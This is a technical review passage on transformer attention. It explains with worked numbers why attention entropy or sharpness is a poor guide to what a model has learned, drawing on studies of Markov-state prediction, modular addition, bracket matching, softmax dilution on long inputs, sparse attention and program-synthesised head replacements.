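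To predict the next symbol, a model has to estimate the current hidden state. Each past symbol is evidence about the state at that time, but the evidence goes stale as the state changes. If a state has probability p at one step, its probability at the next step, before any new symbol arrives, is

(1 − 2x)p + x(1 − p) = 1/3 + (1 − 3x)(p − 1/3)

so each step multiplies the distance from 1/3 by 1 − 3x. With α = 0.6, seeing a state's own symbol raises its probability from 0.33 to 0.60. With x = 0.15, that evidence alone puts the state at 0.48 one step later and at 0.41 after two steps.

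An exact Bayesian update processes the symbols in order and uses each result in the next step, whereas an attention head processes all positions at once and can only add up their separate contributions. The head can still account for evidence fading with distance by giving the symbol n positions back a weight proportional to (1 − 3x)ⁿ. The MLP then converts the sum into values close to the exact probabilities.

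The one-layer models that Piotrowski and colleagues trained closely matched this prediction. At x = 0.15, attention fell by a factor of about 0.55 with each position and hardly depended on the symbols. The theory also predicted the directions of the vectors that the head writes. It worked best for α between 0.2 and 0.6. Piotrowski and colleagues could not explain why it got the sign of the embeddings at the first two positions wrong.

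The theory doesn't determine the weight on the current symbol, because the residual stream also carries that symbol to the output. Rescaling the weights on the earlier symbols to sum to one gives an entropy in a long context of 1.53 nats (about 4.6 effective tokens) at x = 0.15, 2.82 nats at x = 0.05, where states last longer, and 0.36 nats at x = 0.3. In this family of processes, a sharper pattern means that older symbols are less informative, so comparing entropies across values of x wouldn't measure how well each model had learned.

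When x is above 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative. At x = 0.5, for example, the process always leaves its current state, so evidence for a state at one step is evidence against it at the next. Attention weights can't be negative, and models with a single head did worse here. Two heads solved the problem by writing in opposite directions, with one adding evidence from even distances and the other subtracting it from odd ones. In the ideal version, each head's weights fall by a factor of four from one of its positions to the next. This gives an entropy of 0.75 nats over the earlier symbols, so neither head is one-hot, although their roles clearly differ.

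### Adding numbers on a circle

A transformer can solve modular addition perfectly even when its attention can't sharpen. The model reads two numbers, a and b, and outputs the remainder of a + b after division by p. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used p = 59 and compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights were all fixed at the same value, which kept its attention entropy at the maximum. Both reached 100% accuracy.

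In both models, the embeddings arranged the numbers around circles, like the hours on a clock face. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the two models then did different things. The ordinary model used an algorithm that earlier researchers had described and that they call the Clock, which adds the two angles. This involves products of the embeddings' entries, since

cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

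and attention can supply them because it multiplies values by weights that also depend on the input.

The model with fixed attention used the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points and finds which line through the centre of the circle the average lies on. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 3 are at 30° and 90°, and their average lies in the direction of 60°. 7 and 9 have the same sum modulo 12, and their average lies on the same line but in the opposite direction, at 240°. The MLP can treat the two directions alike by computing something close to an absolute value. The method fails for 1 and 7 because they are opposite each other and average to the centre.

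The Pizza algorithm should therefore be less confident when a and b are nearly opposite. A formula that includes this effect explained about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention model's scores on each circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Combining several circles compensated for these low-confidence cases, and the model's accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

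Zhong and colleagues also trained models whose attention blended learned and constant weights. As the learned share rose, the models switched fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock, and wider models needed a larger learned share to switch. The two algorithms don't cover every solution, since only 34% of the one-layer models that solved the task had circular embeddings.

Later work disputes that the algorithms differ. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that one abstract algorithm describes all of these networks. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then re-examined the trained models that Zhong and colleagues published. They grouped the MLP's neurons by the circle each responds to and looked at each group's inputs together. In both models, two dimensions explained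 more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as they should when a network adds two points on a circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in ordinary training.

This reply is persuasive about the first MLP layer because it uses the original networks. Zhong and colleagues' two models still differ in how strongly their scores depend on the distance between a and b, so learned attention evidently changes something. Entropy is a poor guide to what the model learned whether or not the two models use different algorithms. If they do, the one with maximum entropy has still learned a complete solution. If they use the same one, the algorithm doesn't determine the attention pattern.

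### Brackets that almost any pattern can match

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that a model can handle strings of nested brackets perfectly without a sharp head that attends only to the last bracket still open, even though the task seems to call for one.

The proof covers two-layer transformers whose first layer outputs only each bracket's type and depth, where depth is the number of brackets open at that point. It assumes squared-error loss and strings with a maximum depth but any length. Under some further conditions, the model can be optimal at every length only if matched pairs cancel out in the second layer's attention output. If inserting "[ ]" into a string changed that output, inserting it thousands of times would drown out the information about the bracket that is still open.

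This balance condition restricts the attention logits only slightly. The gap between the logits of an opening bracket and its partner must be the same for every closing bracket that attends to them. Uniform attention meets the condition because all its gaps are zero.

In a model with even attention, the vectors for "[" and "]" in "( [ ] {" can cancel, which leaves "(" at depth 1 and "{" at depth 2. The current depth, 2, is also available to the MLP, so it can look up which type is open at that depth and predict "}". Normalisation after the attention step stops the remaining signal from shrinking as the string gets longer. Wen and colleagues trained models with the attention fixed to be even, and these reached more than 99% accuracy. At a position with 28 visible tokens, a correct model's attention entropy can therefore be anything from zero to 3.33 nats.

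The proof's construction does much of the computation in a six-layer MLP whose width grows with the square of both the number of bracket types and the maximum depth. An ordinary transformer has a much shallower MLP in each layer, so the result shows what is possible in principle rather than what a typical model would do.

In experiments closer to ordinary practice, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, one-head models on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of 4. All the models predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly on new strings of the same kind, but most didn't attend mainly to the last open bracket. Their attention maps varied with the random initialisation, the learning rate and the position encoding.

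Variation between two models was measured by summing the squared differences between their attention weights on one 16-bracket string. The average over 40 initialisations was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, close to the 2.85 for random patterns. With a first layer restricted to type and depth, the average was only 0.24, so in that case the freedom the theorem allows led to little variation between runs.

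The comparison with random patterns is hard to interpret. Two one-hot patterns that disagree at one position differ by 2, and the total over the whole string could reach about 30. A score of 2.2 could therefore come from diffuse patterns that differ slightly everywhere or from sharp patterns that disagree at a single bracket. The attention maps are better evidence that the solutions differ.

The trained models also did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, so they hadn't fully learned the general rule. Models that came closer to the balance condition tended to do better on these strings. Penalising models for changing their predictions when matched brackets were added to the front of a string improved both balance and accuracy. Balance therefore tracked what the models had learned, and it depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights.

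### When a pattern does predict the rule

Attention patterns can still reveal which rule a model follows. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings with one type of bracket were valid. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could classify them all correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting. A model's answers on strings with equal numbers in the wrong order, such as "))((()", show which rule it learned.

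They looked for heads whose attention distinguishes positions where more brackets have been closed than opened from all other positions. Models that had such heads on the training data usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. In "))((()", the first three positions have more closed brackets than opened ones, so a head that attended evenly to exactly those three would have an entropy of 1.10 nats. Whether a head predicts use of the nesting rule depends on where it attends, and it doesn't have to be one-hot.

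When Li and colleagues removed the heads, they found that some types had made the model worse at following the nesting rule. An attention pattern can therefore be a reliable sign of what a model has learned without being part of how the model applies it.

### Sharp heads spread out on longer inputs

An algorithm for finding the largest number in a list should work for a list of any length. A softmax head that does this by attending to one item fails once the list is long enough, even if it still ranks the items correctly. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved this for transformers with a finite vocabulary and continuous layers, whose logits stay within fixed limits. If the largest and smallest logits differ by at most δ, no token among n can have a weight above exp(δ)/n, which goes to zero as n grows, in line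 with the logit-gap formula.

They measured the spread δ in Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average over the heads of Gemma 2B was 5.69. At this length, a head with that spread can give at most 7% of its weight to a single token. The largest spread was 14.78, which would allow a near one-hot pattern at lengths up to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The theorem therefore applies to every head, but some heads reach the limit at much shorter lengths than others.

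In a small experiment, Veličković and colleagues trained a one-head model to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% for 16 items, 81.3% for 256, 53.8% for 1,024 and 12.4% for 16,384. Sharpening the softmax after training, whenever its entropy was high, raised accuracy only slightly, to 57.7% for 1,024 items and 14.0% for 16,384. As with the flip-flop models, sharpening can't correct a wrong ranking.

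Retrieval from large document collections shows the same gap between ranking and sharpness. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to read 256 documents at a time and name the one that answers a query. On one dataset, its first choice was right for 95.8% of queries with 500 documents, but for only 0.2% with 10,000. In one layer, the correct document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew.

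Individual heads still ranked the correct document first more often than the model named it, although their ranking also got worse. A head whose entropy has risen on a long input may therefore still rank the correct document above the others.

A common remedy is to make the logits grow with the length of the input. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) multiplies them by s ln n, where s is learned and n is the number of tokens. If one token's original logit is Δ above the rest, its weight becomes n^(sΔ) times that of each other token. This ratio grows faster than the number of other tokens if sΔ is greater than 1. *TabICLv2* (2026), which describes a model for tabular data, cites a theoretical result that scaling by ln n is necessary to keep attention sharp.

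Gollapudi and colleagues combined this kind of scaling with a limit on how many documents the middle layers attend to. Accuracy with 10,000 documents rose from 0.2% to 20.0%, close to the 20.2% of a conventional search model built from the same language model.

Another approach lets attention weights be exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) replaces softmax with entmax, a family of functions that subtract a threshold from the logits and set negative results to zero. In the simplest member of the family, logits of 2, 1.5 and 0.2 give a threshold of 1.25 and weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Adding any number of tokens with logits below 1.25 would leave these weights unchanged. However long the input is, the entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of tokens with non-zero weight.

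Their full method, ASEntmax, also learns how each head should rescale its logits as the input grows. They trained small models on sequences of 64 tokens and tested them on longer ones:

| Task | Test length relative to training | Softmax | Softmax scaled by ln n | ASEntmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling values for given keys | 1,024 times | 3.0% | 26.7% | 95.3% |
| Copying | 64 times | 85.5% | 95.8% | 86.6% |
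| Reversing | 4 times | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.4% |
| Sorting | 4 times | 0.0% | 0.0% | 79.7% |

All three versions scored at least 99.9% on recall at the training length, so that score didn't show which had learned a procedure that works on longer inputs. Completely removing irrelevant tokens made a large difference on three of the four tasks, while scaled softmax did best at copying. Every version failed at sorting at eight times the training length, which suggests that keeping attention concentrated isn't enough when a task depends on the order of the whole list.

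Vasylenko and colleagues found a similar advantage in language models with 420 million parameters. On inputs eight times as long as those in training, the ASEntmax model retrieved a planted passkey 97.4% of the time, compared with 0.8% for the softmax model.

Diluted attention doesn't always make the answer wrong, because normalisation can restore a weak signal, as in the even-attention solution for brackets. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) proposes normalising after attention as a general way to handle longer inputs.

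### Replacing heads with programs

Nobody has a list of the algorithms that a language model's heads should learn. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) therefore uses another language model to write them. The model was given examples of a head's strongest attention weights and asked for a Python program that predicts the head's attention weights from the text alone. It revised its best program once after seeing where that program had gone wrong. This produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B, for about $150.

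A program's score is the sum of the smaller of the real and predicted weights at every pair of positions, divided by the sum of the larger ones, so a perfect match scores 1. For 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, another head's program fitted better than the one written for that head. With the best available program for each head, the mean score in GPT-2 was 0.69 in the main text but 0.61 in an appendix. Many heads therefore follow a few common patterns, and a good fit doesn't show that the language model's program describes what an individual head does.

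The stronger test is to replace a head's attention weights with a program's and run the model, leaving the head's values and output matrix unchanged. Hayes and colleagues replaced the best-fitting heads first. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average. Accuracy on six question-answering tests held up until they had replaced 30–40% of the heads. When they instead used programs for a different kind of pattern, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads replaced, so the models were sensitive to where these heads attended.

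Part of this success comes from heads that do very little. For roughly the first quarter of TinyLlama's heads, setting their output to zero raised perplexity about as little as replacing them with programs. In GPT-2, the two methods gave similar results on the question-answering tests until about half the heads had been replaced or zeroed. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the first heads they replaced were largely attention sinks. The programs do clearly better than zeroing only for the heads replaced later.

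They did not compare a head's entropy with how easy it was to replace. The sinks suggest that some sharp heads are easy to replace, but the score depends more on how predictable a head is than on how sharp it is. If a head puts 0.9 of its weight on the first token, a program that always picks the first token scores 0.82. A program that spreads its weight evenly would perfectly match a head that does the same. But a one-hot head that chooses tokens by content is hard to match, because a program that picks the right token 70% of the time scores only 0.54. The sharp heads most likely to copy or retrieve may therefore be among the hardest to match with a program. Plotting the scores against entropy, with sinks left out, would show whether they are.
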